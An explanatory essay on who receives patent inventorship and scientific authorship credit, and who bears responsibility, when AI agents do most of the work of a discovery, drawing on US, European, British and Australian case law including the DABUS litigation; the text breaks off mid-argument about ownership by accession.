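# Credit and responsibility for discoveries made largely by AI agents

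## What it means to be credited with a discovery, and to answer for it

Credit for a discovery comes mainly through a patent or a scientific paper. A patent names an inventor, and its owner can stop others from using the invention for some years. A paper names authors, who may gain a reputation, a post or a prize from it. Both customs rest on the assumption that a human had the idea. Colleagues, courts and the public also use these names to know whom to question if the result turns out to be false or dangerous. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task of many steps, such as a research project, with little human direction. An agent can do most of the work behind an invention, a paper or a proof, yet patent offices and journals still look for a human to name.

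Suppose an employee of a small drug company gives an agent a single instruction: find a protein that binds tightly to GM2A, a human protein implicated in the inherited disease GM2 gangliosidosis. The agent reads about the target, writes specifications, runs design software and returns a few dozen candidates. A contract laboratory makes and tests them, and one works. The company wants to patent the molecule and publish a paper about it.

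In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent research the biology of GM2A and describe in plain English the proteins that might bind to it. A second model, Prompteina, turned those descriptions into structures. Of 89 designs tested in the laboratory, nine bound GM2A, for which nobody had previously reported a binder designed from scratch. The strongest had an apparent dissociation constant of 107 nanomolar (roughly the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so a lower figure means tighter binding). In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for designs from general-purpose models.

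The paper on GM2A has ten authors, all human. They built the design model and organised the campaign, so their claim to credit does not depend on who wrote the prompts. The employee in the example typed one sentence, so that case is much harder.

### Patents, claims and three roles

A patent prohibits others from commercially making, using, selling or importing an invention without the owner's consent. It generally lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region for which an office granted it. In exchange, the applicant must disclose the invention in enough detail for an ordinary practitioner to reproduce it. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, give the usual justification that inventors would have reason to keep valuable inventions secret if free-riders could copy them at will.

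The patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, determine what it covers. Claim 1 of the company's patent might cover any protein that has a particular amino acid sequence and binds GM2A. Claim 2 might cover a medicine containing the protein, and claim 3 a method of treating patients with it. Lawyers judge inventorship against these claims, not against the research project as a whole. The employee may have chosen the disease, found the money and ordered the tests but contributed nothing to claim 1, because the agent supplied the sequence that defines the protein.

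A patent involves three roles that people often confuse in everyday speech. The inventor made the invention, the applicant files for the patent, and the owner holds it. A company can be an applicant. *Persons entitled to file application* (2019), from the European Patent Office (EPO), allows any natural or legal person to file. But a company cannot be an inventor, who "must be a natural person" according to the EPO's *Examination of formal requirements*. The United States has the same rule.

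Under Article 60 of the European Patent Convention, which appears in the EPO's *Persons entitled to apply for and obtain a European patent*, the right to a European patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title. If the inventor is an employee, the law of the country where they mainly work determines whether the right passes to the employer. A company therefore gets the right from a person, through a contract or a statute. If no human invented the protein, it is unclear what the company could have acquired or from whom.

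An owner can sell the patent or license it, which means letting another firm use the invention on agreed terms. The inventor may by then have no financial stake left. But *Article 62* of the convention (text in IPPT's online collection) still gives the inventor a right against the applicant or owner to have the EPO record the inventor's name.

### What an examiner checks, and what the office takes on trust

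A patent examiner compares each claim with the prior art, which is everything already public. The invention must be new, and it must not be obvious, meaning that a person of ordinary skill in the field would not have reached it anyway. In Europe, this second requirement is called an inventive step. The invention must also have some industrial use, be fully described in the application, and be of a kind that can be patented. Many countries exclude scientific theories and mathematical methods, so someone who finds a proof cannot expect a patent on the mathematics as such and depends on the customs of science for credit.

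Because a patent requires novelty, it is also safer to file before publishing. In many countries an inventor's own publication counts as prior art, so a company that posts its paper before filing may lose the chance to patent its invention. Some countries allow a grace period, usually of six to twelve months.

Examiners have to assess an agent's output carefully because it may mix new material with old. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed aptamers (short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen molecule) against two proteins, over three rounds of about a thousand candidates each. The strong binders, with preliminary apparent affinities of 24.6 to 133 nanomolar, came from motifs that the agents had taken from the literature and re-engineered. Designs made from scratch bound only weakly, at more than 1,000 nanomolar.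 A working molecule therefore doesn't prove that the idea behind it is new, whether a person or an agent produced it.

Patent offices give far less scrutiny to who made the invention. The United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which its examiners now follow, presumes that the people named on the application are the true inventors. In Europe, the applicant must file a designation naming the inventor, but *Mention of the inventor* (2020), from the European Patent Office (EPO), sets out the rule that the office "shall not verify the accuracy of the designation". The EPO also treats the applicant as entitled to the patent unless somebody disputes it.

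There is a practical case for this trust. Examiners have the application and the prior art but no access to the laboratory, and most inventors had little reason to lie about something their colleagues could contradict. With agents, though, the USPTO will reject the claims if the company names the agent as inventor, but will let the application go forward if it names the employee, whatever the employee did. Nobody may question the employee's role until a rival or a former colleague raises it.

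### AI-assisted and AI-generated inventions

In an AI-assisted invention, a person who used AI contributed enough to count as an inventor. In an AI-generated invention, the essential idea came from an AI system. The test of inventorship in the United States is conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in the mind. According to the USPTO, a general goal or a research plan does not count as conception.

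Two versions of the GM2A case show the difference. In one, the employee is a protein chemist who suspects that a certain patch of the target is vulnerable, tells the agent which residues the new protein should touch and what fold it should have, and reworks the candidates that come back. She has at least a serious argument that she is the inventor, although a description of desirable features may still fall short of the particular molecule in claim 1. In the other, the employee types the one-line instruction and forwards the results to the laboratory, so he started with only a goal and learned of the molecule from the agent.

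Prompteina accepts both kinds of input, since a user can specify anything from an overall shape to individual contacts between the binder and its target. In the GM2A campaign of Lee and colleagues, the agent wrote the specifications. An agent can now write the detailed brief that the chemist would have cited as her contribution. The two versions might also lead to identical patent applications, with the same claims and data and one human name.

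The USPTO has no separate category for the one-line version. It classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" without becoming inventors. The agent is therefore a tool in US practice, but that classification doesn't determine whether the employee conceived anything.

### Authorship, priority and prizes

Authorship of a paper has its own requirements. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authorship confers credit and implies responsibility and accountability for the published work. An author must meet all four ICMJE criteria, which AMWA's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions* reproduces for medical writers. The author must have (1) contributed substantially to the idea or design of the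 work, or to getting, analysing or interpreting the data; (2) drafted the text or reviewed it critically; (3) approved the final version; and (4) agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are properly investigated. Contributors who do not meet all four belong in the acknowledgements. In January 2026 the ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in publishing to its recommendations.

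Having the idea is one of several ways to meet the first criterion. The scientist who ran the binding tests and helped write them up can be an author of the GM2A paper without being an inventor of the protein. The reverse also happens, when someone conceives a molecule but takes no part in the paper. The patent and the paper can therefore name different people without either being wrong.

Scientific priority is the credit for being first. No office grants it; a researcher claims it by making the result public, nowadays often as a preprint, and colleagues accept or dispute the claim through citation and argument. They can also divide the credit, as they did between Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, whose papers on natural selection were read together in 1858. Under European patent law, by contrast, if two people independently make the same invention, only the one with the earlier filing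 date has the right to a patent, provided that the earlier application is published. Agents may make such duplication more common, since two firms can give much the same instruction to the same agent in the same week.

Prizes concentrate credit further, since the Nobel Prize in Chemistry can go to at most three people a year. In 2024 one half went to David Baker, a co-author of the GM2A paper, for computational protein design, and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Crediting a system's builders, as the AlphaFold award did, is workable when they set out to solve the problem that the system solved. It is less convincing for a general-purpose agent whose developers may never have heard of GM2A.

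Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue that judging a result and allocating credit for it are separate tasks, and that universities do both. Credit matters to a hiring or grant committee because it reads past work partly to predict what the candidate will do next. If the committee cannot separate the person's contribution from the machine's, the record is much less useful for that prediction, even when every result in it is correct.

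### Four things that "responsibility" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for an agent's discovery may be asking any of four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

One is holding the rights to the protein, which means being able to license it, sell it or sue over it. In the example, the employer holds these rights if there is a valid patent. The owner does not need to understand how the design came about.

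Being credited with a discovery also means vouching that the result is true. Whoever vouches has to explain the evidence, deal with doubts, and correct or retract the paper if it fails. This responsibility falls on the user, the employee whose name is on the paper, and it requires some competence. A molecule can look like a binder because it sticks to many things besides its target, and the aptamer agents had to diagnose artefacts in their own tests and reduce off-target reactivity between rounds. An author who could not have spotted such a problem is vouching for a result he cannot check. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this "unowned judgment" and gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper without being able to evaluate or defend them.

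Responsibility can also mean paying for harm. If the protein becomes a drug and injures patients, they will first seek compensation from the company that sold it. But suppose the agent, while searching for binding data, damages another laboratory's database because of a defect that neither the employee nor the company could have known about. The laboratory then has reason to make a claim against the AI developer. Whether it would win depends on the jurisdiction, the contracts and the proof of fault. A person who is accountable in the full sense must explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong or harmful.

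The last meaning is having been able to supervise the work closely enough to notice a mistake and stop it. In the example, perhaps nobody could. *AutoBinder Agent* (2026) presents a fully automated workflow, from the choice of target to the list of candidates, and describes easier use by non-experts as an advantage. This is a real benefit, but it also means that the user may be unable to judge the intermediate steps. The employee's managers saw only the outcome, and the developer never saw this run. A contract can assign rights and a signature can assign the duty to vouch for the work, but neither can change whether anyone was able to supervise it at the time.

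Large laboratories have had this split for decades. Senior scientists sign papers on experiments they did not witness, and companies own inventions their directors could not explain. In those laboratories, however, somebody, such as a doctoral student, a technician or a collaborator abroad, had usually carried out each step and could answer for it. When an agent carries out the steps, there may be no such person. Ye draws here on research into "moral crumple zones", situations in which people blame the nearest human even though that human had little control.

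People may also lose credit for work they understand and stand behind once others learn that AI contributed. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues for fear of looking lazy or careless. A provenance record, a log made at the time that shows what the AI produced and what people decided, would help in both situations by showing where a judgment came from. But as Ye argues, it cannot show whether anyone has understood that judgment well enough to defend it.

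## Who counted as the inventor before AI agents, up to 2017

Courts developed the law of inventorship to settle disputes between people, often after an invention had begun to make money. Typically, a company sued for infringement argues that the patent left out someone who helped. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can use or license it without asking the others, so permission from one omitted inventor may be enough for a competitor to use the invention.

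### AZT and the test of conception

The standard account of conception, the US test for inventorship, comes from *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994). In that case the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, had to decide whether government scientists who tested the HIV drug AZT were also its co-inventors.

Scientists identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in mid-1984. The drug company Burroughs Wellcome then screened compounds against two mouse retroviruses, relatives of HIV, and found that AZT worked against both at low concentrations. By February 6, 1985, it had drafted a patent application on using AZT to treat people with HIV. The company did not test against live HIV itself, so it sent a sample, under the name Compound S, to Samuel Broder's group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In mid-February, Broder's colleague Mitsuya found that AZT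 was active against HIV in human cells. The company filed its application on March 16.

In 1991 the generic drug maker Barr sought approval to sell AZT, followed by another, Novopharm. Both admitted that their products would infringe the patents as they stood, but argued that the NIH scientists should have been named as inventors. Barr had a licence from the government, which Barr said owned the scientists' share of the patents.

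The court held that the "definite and permanent idea" needed for conception must be a particular solution to the problem, "not just a general goal or research plan". Finding a treatment for AIDS is a goal, and screening compounds against mouse viruses is a plan. Giving a person with AIDS an effective amount of AZT by mouth is the solution that claim 1 of the first AZT patent covers. The inventor must have every feature of the claim in mind.

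The idea must also be clear enough that "only ordinary skill would be necessary" to carry it out. Conception is incomplete if a competent practitioner who received the inventor's description would still need extensive research or experimentation to make the invention work. Because conception happens in the mind, the inventor has to corroborate it, preferably with a document from the time.

An inventor can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. Barr and Novopharm argued that in a field as uncertain as HIV research, an untested idea is only a hope. The court held instead that an inventor's confidence, and even the reasons for choosing an approach, are irrelevant to conception. Finding out whether the idea works is part of reduction to practice, which means making the invention work or describing it fully in a patent application.

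This settled the matter for five of the six patents. The draft application gave the structure of AZT, which chemists already knew, and explained how to formulate the drug and treat a patient with it. Its doses matched those that US regulators later approved. The NIH tests were brief, and nobody had to rework the idea afterwards. The judges accepted that Broder and Mitsuya had used considerable skill and that very few others could have interpreted the results, but held that the two scientists were confirming an idea that was already complete.

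The sixth patent claimed a method of using AZT to raise the number of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Broder had reported such a rise in July 1985, after a first study in patients. The trial judge reasoned that the rise was an obvious consequence of stopping the virus, so the company's scientists must have had it in mind. The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning because conception depends on what the named inventors actually thought rather than what a skilled person could have thought. In the company's favor, the draft application described how HIV depletes T-cells, and the study plan called for counting them. But Broder testified that "no one knew whether there was such a thing as recovery", since an earlier drug had acted against HIV without restoring the cells. The court sent the question back to the trial court.

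Judge Lourie dissented on this patent. He argued that nobody can treat HIV patients with AZT without also raising their T-cell counts, so the increase came with the first invention. He compared separating the two to calling the use of aspirin for pain one invention and the triggering of its pain-relieving mechanism another. The majority's approach follows more directly from the rule that inventorship depends on the claim, though his objection has some force. Under that rule, a company can conceive the use of a drug without conceiving an effect that it claims separately.

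### When nobody can have the idea before the result

Sometimes an inventor cannot form a definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. US lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The Federal Circuit applied the doctrine in *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (1991) to the human gene for erythropoietin (EPO), a protein that stimulates red blood cell production.

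Fu-Kuen Lin of the biotechnology company Amgen isolated the gene in 1983. Edward Fritsch, at the rival Genetics Institute, did so in 1984, but his side said he had thought of the successful search strategy in 1981. The strategy was to make two sets of short DNA probes, covering the possible codes for two stretches of the protein, and use them to find the gene in a library of human DNA. US law at that time favoured the first person to invent, so an earlier conception could have defeated Amgen's patent.

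But Amgen's claim covered the isolated DNA sequence, not the search for it. In 1981 nobody knew that sequence, and even the published order of the protein's amino acids was partly wrong. Several companies had tried Fritsch's approach and failed. The court held that to conceive a chemical compound, an inventor must be able to distinguish it from other materials and have a way of obtaining it. Describing a gene only by what it does amounts to "a wish to know the identity of any material with that biological property". Neither Fritsch nor Lin had conceived the sequence until he isolated it, and Lin isolated it first.

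The one-line instruction in the GM2A example, to find a protein that binds tightly to a given target, looks very much like such a wish. The user named a biological property and left the structure open. Fritsch had a little more, a general idea of how to search for the gene, and it still wasn't enough.

The generic drug makers in the AZT case tried to extend this reasoning to every unpredictable science. The Federal Circuit refused, holding that uncertainty about a whole field does not prevent conception, although later experiments can show that a particular idea was still too unsettled. AZT was a known compound with a known method of preparation, whereas the sequence of the EPO gene was unknown until Lin determined it. Lourie, who had written the *Amgen* opinion, objected to the part about later experiments. He wrote that a later failure cannot make a complete idea incomplete, and that judges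 should compare the idea with the claim and look for independent evidence of the idea's date.

The court said that neither scientist had invented EPO or its gene. Lin became the inventor of the purified and isolated sequence because he was the first to obtain and characterise it. US law therefore already allowed a person to be credited with a structure he had not devised, though Lin had also done the difficult work of finding it.

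### How much help an inventor may take

Patent law allows inventors to rely on help from other people. The Federal Circuit's *Hess v. Advanced Cardiovascular Systems Inc* (1997) quotes two earlier decisions that say so. In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse remained the sole inventor of his telegraph although he had consulted scientists. It made no difference whether he learned "from books, or from conversation with men skilled in the science". *Shatterproof Glass* (1985) adds that an inventor may use "the services, ideas, and aid of others" while perfecting an invention.

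*Hess* concerned a balloon catheter, a tube that doctors insert into a narrowed artery before inflating a small balloon at its end. Two doctors at Stanford, John Simpson and Edward Robert, had tried two kinds of plastic but couldn't make a good balloon from either. They turned to Robert Hess, an engineer at the materials company Raychem. Hess suggested the company's heat-shrinkable tubing, gave them samples, and showed them how to form a balloon and attach it without glue. The doctors then experimented for at least four or five hours on most days. They used a different technique to form the balloon, and worked out their own seal when the glue-free joint leaked.

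Hess claimed to be a co-inventor years after the patent issued, and only after a competitor in an infringement suit had raised his part in the work. The court rejected his claim because the principles he explained were in textbooks and, in its view, he had done no more than a skilled salesman would. It also required clear and convincing evidence from anyone challenging the names on a patent, because even honest witnesses are tempted to remember who thought of what in their own favor. A good laboratory notebook can therefore matter as much as the contribution itself.

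A helper who supplies part of the idea may also count as an inventor. The usual test comes from the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp* (1998), a dispute over a plastic lens for the eye. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, designed a lens whose supports ended in smooth loops so that they would not snag delicate tissue. He then met William Link, who ran a lens manufacturer and suggested making the lens and supports from a single piece of plastic. Pannu's patent claimed a one-piece lens and named only Pannu as the inventor.

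Under the Pannu factors, a joint inventor must (1) contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention; (2) make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention; and (3) do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Link's suggestion of one-piece construction had gone into both the design and the claim, which helped him on the first factor. The second would depend on how much one-piece construction mattered compared with the snag-resistant loops. The third would go against him if he had only told Pannu how manufacturers normally made lenses. The Federal Circuit held that a reasonable jury could find that Link was an inventor, and sent the case back without deciding whether he was.

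The second factor can be decisive even when the suggestion appears in a claim. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Reverses Delaware Court on Question of Joint Inventorship* (2023) reports a later dispute over a method of precooking bacon and other meat. A man named Howard had allegedly suggested preheating the meat in an infrared oven. The trial court ruled that he was a joint inventor, but the appeals court reversed because his contribution was "insignificant in quality".

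A US patent that omits a joint inventor is invalid unless the owner can correct it, usually by adding the missing name. That remedy works only if a person supplied the missing part of the idea. The rule about using the aid of others also depends on the helper being a person. Hess could have been a co-inventor if he had contributed more, but if a machine had made that larger contribution, there would be no name to add.

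### Devisers and creative contributions

In Britain, section 7(3) of the Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". In *Yeda v Rhone-Poulenc* (2007), the House of Lords took this to mean the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. Contributing only a conventional feature of a claim is not enough. A British court would thus have asked whether one-piece construction was part of the inventive concept of Pannu's lens, not just whether the claim mentioned it. Australian courts similarly identify the inventive concept and then ask whether each person's contribution had a material effect on it, as Mark Summerfield explains in Patentology's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Patent Law, Part 2* (2018).

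German courts require a creative contribution (*schöpferischer Beitrag*) from each joint inventor. The contribution must have influenced the solution, but it does not have to be patentable on its own. Carrying out someone else's instructions does not count.

The same people would often qualify under each of these tests. But the American test of conception emphasizes having the complete idea in mind, while "deviser" and "creative contribution" put more weight on producing that idea. The difference hardly matters when a chemist designs a molecule herself, but it could matter a good deal when a computer generates the structure and she reads it off a screen.

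### Inventions that computers had already made

Computers may have been producing patentable inventions since the 1990s. In the article *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2016) collected the best-known examples and argued that computers had been doing this for decades and that the law should recognise them as inventors. Abbott (2019) later sent the article to the USPTO with a shorter statement of the same argument.

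His first example is the Creativity Machine, which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler disclosed in 1994. It joined two artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Disturbances in the connections of one network made it produce new patterns, and the other picked out those that seemed valuable. Thaler patented the machine as his own invention. He is also listed as the sole inventor on a second patent, *Neural Network Based Prototyping System and Method*, granted in December 1998, but he says the Creativity Machine invented what that patent covers.

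According to Abbott, the USPTO's file on that patent doesn't mention a computer inventor, and Thaler signed the usual declaration about who the inventors were. The machine's role is harder to establish, because Abbott's evidence is what Thaler said on his company's website, in publications and in an interview. Abbott adds the condition "if Dr. Thaler's claims are accurate". The same caution applies to the cross-bristle design of an Oral-B toothbrush, which Thaler says the machine produced after he supplied existing brush designs and data on how well each one cleaned.

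The second example is John Koza's work on genetic programming, a method that imitates evolution. A computer generates many candidate designs, scores them against a target, then mutates and recombines the better ones over many rounds. By 2010, Koza had counted at least 31 cases in which such programs had matched or infringed an existing patent or produced something that might deserve a new one. Only two of these might have deserved a new patent. One of the two led to a January 2005 US patent on industrial controllers, which adjust a machine continuously to hold a chosen output, as cruise control does with a car's speed.

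Abbott writes that the program created the content of this patent without human intervention, and that the USPTO apparently did not know this. Koza told him that "the whole invention was created by a computer", but that the team's lawyer had advised them to consider themselves the inventors. The patent record, *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers* (Keane, Koza and Streeter, 2005), confirms the grant date and lists all three as inventors.

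Judging by the claims, "the whole invention" seems an overstatement. Claim 1, which Patentology reproduces, describes a conventional controller with a new formula for setting one of its parameters. Some of the formula's constants run to ten significant figures, and Summerfield accepts that no control engineer would naturally have arrived at it without a computer. The program therefore seems to have contributed a formula to a type of controller that engineers had understood since the 1920s, although the formula was the only new thing in the claim.

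The method was not much of a secret either. The three men filed their application on July 12, 2002. At a conference held from July 15 to 18, Keane, Koza and Streeter (2002) described how the design had come about in the title of their paper, *Automatic Synthesis Using Genetic Programming of an Improved General-Purpose Controller*. The USPTO had also granted Koza, Keane and colleagues (2003) an earlier patent, *Method and Apparatus for Automatic Synthesis Controllers*, which listed five human inventors. Abbott is probably right that nobody told the examiner to regard the computer as an inventor, but the absence of a computer inventor from the file is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears, especially since the applicants were publicising the computer's role elsewhere.

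### Was there a human inventor anyway?

Summerfield thought Koza's team were the inventors because, in his view, an inventor is whoever recognises that a result is new and useful, however it came about. He cites *Townsend v. Smith* (1929), in which a machine for cutting screw threads had a gear with the wrong number of teeth. The improvement existed by accident before Townsend realised its use, and that realisation was the conception. Koza's team had chosen the problem and the search method, and they could see that the resulting formula was valuable.

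The *Amgen* reasoning gives this view some support. Before the program ran, the team had a goal and a search method but no formula, just as Fritsch had no sequence in 1981. They could have a definite idea of the formula only once they saw it, so conception would have come with the result. It is less clear whether reading a finished answer is enough, because Lin had isolated his gene himself and Townsend had to notice a use that nobody had pointed out to him.

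Abbott accepts that, if a computer cannot be an inventor, people who recognise the significance of its output would probably qualify. He thinks this is a bad rule. Suppose somebody asks an AI to design a phone battery with twice the usual life, and it returns a report titled "Design for Improved iPhone Battery", with complete schematics. Recognising that as an invention takes no insight. The first person to notice it might be an intern or a visitor, who would then have a better claim than the person who set the task. And nobody would call someone an inventor for giving a friend the same instruction.

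Abbott proposed naming the computer as inventor and giving the patent to its owner. A computer does not respond to incentives, but the people who build and pay for it do, and without patents they might keep its inventions secret. The US statute calls inventors "individuals". Abbott reads this as a way to exclude corporations, written in 1952 by legislators who were not thinking about computers. The requirement that an inventor perform a mental act comes from the courts, which used it mainly to decide when somebody had made an invention.

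He also points out that in 1952 Congress abolished the "flash of genius" test, under which some courts had refused patents on the products of long trial and error. He argues that if how an invention came about is legally irrelevant, whether a mind was involved should be irrelevant too. This is the weakest part of his case, because the 1952 change concerned whether an invention deserves a patent, and the AZT decision kept that question separate from who conceived the invention. Patent law can therefore disregard the method of invention and still require a human inventor.

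The argument from incentives is better, though Abbott concedes that there was little quantitative evidence for it. Patents also have drawbacks, and he acknowledges that software developers often innovate without them. Developers might have built inventive machines anyway, for profit or reputation.

Writing in Patentology, Summerfield disputed the factual premise instead. He argued that machine-learning systems did only what their designers had built them to do, and that an AI that could produce a patentable result in a field its makers had not foreseen was science fiction. He also noted that people like Koza had professional and commercial reasons to call their software inventive, which remains a fair warning about evidence from a machine's creator. His account of machine learning described the systems of 2018 reasonably well, but general-purpose models were designing working protein binders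 by 2026.

Abbott believed that the USPTO was handling many more computer-made inventions without being told that a computer had made them. He inferred this from the absence of applications naming computers as inventors, since he thought computers were inventing more and more. But applicants may have left computers off because they believed, as Koza's lawyer did, that the people who ran the program were the inventors. Abbott found no court decision on whether a computer could be an inventor, and the question reached the patent offices only in 2018, when Thaler began filing applications that named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor.

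## The attempts to name an AI system as inventor, 2018–2023

### The two applications

On October 17, 2018, Thaler applied to the British and European patent offices for a patent on a food container. On November 7 he applied for another, on a flashing light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. Neither application named an inventor. When the offices asked for one, he replied in July 2019 that the inventor was DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", an AI system he had created and owned. That month he also filed both inventions in the United States, under the titles "Fractal Container" and "Neural Flame". In September he combined them in an international application, which later reached the Australian office.

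According to a description reproduced in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), DABUS consists of many artificial neural networks that hold memories and connect themselves into chains, each representing an idea and its likely consequences. When a chain connects to a network that holds a memory of an especially important consequence, the system strengthens or weakens the chain according to the advantages it offers. Thaler told the European Patent Office (EPO) that DABUS had generated both inventions and had also identified what was new about them. Summerfield had treated Koza's team as inventors because he thought a person could invent by recognising the value of a computer's output. If Thaler's claim is true, that ground for naming a human inventor is missing for the DABUS inventions.

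Thaler meant these as test cases. Abbott and the patent attorney Robert Jehan represented him in Britain, and Abbott also argued the American appeal. Their project filed parallel applications around the world to establish that AI systems can invent and that the systems' owners can patent the results.

No court tested Thaler's account of what DABUS had done. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin wrote that nobody had investigated it, because the patent office could not question an applicant's statements of fact. The American patent office chose not to challenge the account, so the judges there had to accept it. In Australia, the parties agreed that the invention was the output of DABUS and that Thaler was not the inventor.

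The claim that DABUS made the inventions by itself was open to question. It was undisputed in the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) that Thaler had created DABUS and set it up to produce them. That makes him an obvious candidate for inventor, depending on how much of the problem and the answer he supplied. He had also credited his machines with earlier inventions, such as the toothbrush, on little evidence but his own word. The DABUS rulings therefore answer the hypothetical question of whether a patent could name a machine as inventor if the machine had made the invention entirely by itself.

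### The meaning of "inventor"

In the United States, the USPTO returned Thaler's applications as incomplete because they lacked a valid inventor. He had signed the inventor's declaration on DABUS's behalf and filed a document assigning all of DABUS's rights to himself. A district court upheld the office's decision, and the Federal Circuit affirmed that ruling in *Thaler v. Vidal* on August 5, 2022. The court reasoned that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual," which it read to mean a human being.

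Since 2011, the US patent statute has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. It does not define "individual", but in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the Supreme Court held that the word ordinarily means a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The Federal Circuit found no such indication in the patent statute, which refers to an inventor as "himself" or "herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. The judges observed that Thaler had made this declaration himself and that nothing in the record showed that an AI system could hold beliefs, though they did not decide whether one could.

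Thaler pointed out that the statute allows "whoever invents" something to obtain a patent, and that its provision on infringement uses "whoever" to include companies. The court replied that anyone who wants a patent must still meet the statute's other conditions, including its definition of an inventor.

He also used Abbott's argument from the abolition of the "flash of genius" test. The court answered that the provision abolishing the test concerns obviousness and cannot override a provision that specifically defines who may be an inventor. It cited its earlier decisions that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors.

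The court held that an inventor must be human, which decided the appeal. It therefore never applied the test of conception to DABUS or to Thaler, who maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. The decision does not address the harder case in which a human and an AI system both contributed. In April 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

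In Australia, Thaler won at first. The Australian statute doesn't define "inventor", and on July 30, 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court held that the word could cover an AI system. He called "inventor" an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", which can refer to a person or thing that does the job. "Computer" once meant a person who performed calculations, and he thought the meaning of "inventor" could change in the same way.

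Beach's other reasons were practical. He believed that machines had been producing patentable results for some time with little or no human help. If a machine alone had created such a result and the law allowed only human inventors, there might be no inventor, and an otherwise patentable invention would go unprotected. He thought this contradicted the Australian statute's stated object of promoting economic wellbeing through technological innovation. He accepted that only a person could apply for a patent or own one, but thought the patent office had confused who can own an invention with who can make it.

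That distinction is sound but limited, since inventors and owners are often different people. The argument from language is weaker. "Computer" came to mean a machine because people began to use it that way, but the Australian official who first refused the application had noted that nobody had offered evidence of such a change for "inventor". On appeal, the Full Court also noted that most of Beach's technical background, and his account of AI in drug research, had never been in evidence.

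Five judges, sitting as the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, unanimously reversed Beach's decision on April 13, 2022. Lewis Silkin's *Australia clarifies its DABUS AI inventorship position* (2022) reports that they traced the right to a patent through the history of Australian legislation to "human endeavour". They concluded that the law presupposes an invention arising from the mind of a natural person. They disagreed with Beach about a section that lists who may receive a patent: the inventor, someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, someone who derives title from either, or the legal representative of any of these who has died. Beach had read the list as four independent routes, so an owner could qualify even if there was no human inventor. Allens, the law firm that acted for Thaler, explains in *Australia clarifies its position on AI inventorship* (2022) that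 the Full Court read every entitlement as ultimately deriving from a human inventor.

The High Court of Australia refused Thaler leave to appeal on November 11, 2022. It seems to have been less comfortable with the agreed facts than the British judges were. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts the Australian court's approach with that of Lord Kitchin, who thought it entirely proper to take Thaler's statements at face value. New Zealand's patent office also required a human inventor, and the country's High Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2023.

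### How the right could pass from DABUS to Thaler

Even a court that accepted DABUS as the inventor would have had to explain why the patent should go to Thaler. On his first European form, he claimed the right to it as DABUS's employer, and nine days later he changed this to successor in title. Yet the document he attached stated that machines have no legal personality and cannot own property. If DABUS never held a right to the invention, Thaler could not have acquired that right as its successor.

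The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal refused the food container application on December 21, 2021, in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021). Its decision on the beacon, *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021), is almost identical. The Board held that an inventor must be "a person with legal capacity". It relied on the ordinary dictionary meaning of the word and on Article 60 of the European Patent Convention, which initially gives the right to a patent to the inventor, who must therefore be capable of having rights. The Board added that the rules on naming inventors exist mainly to protect the inventor's own rights, to help with claims for compensation under national law, and to show where the applicant's entitlement comes from, purposes that naming a machine does not serve.

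The reference to legal capacity is a little puzzling, because a child who cannot sign a binding contract can still invent. Just Patent Law's *J 8/20* (2022) suggests that the Board probably did not intend to add a requirement, and that an applicant can name any human as inventor.

In Britain, Thaler tried to avoid the problem of succession. Under section 7 of the Patents Act 1977, a patent may go to the inventor, to someone who already owned the whole of the property in the invention when it was made, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". An employer usually qualifies as such an owner without any transfer. Thaler argued that he did too, because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a tree also owns its fruit.

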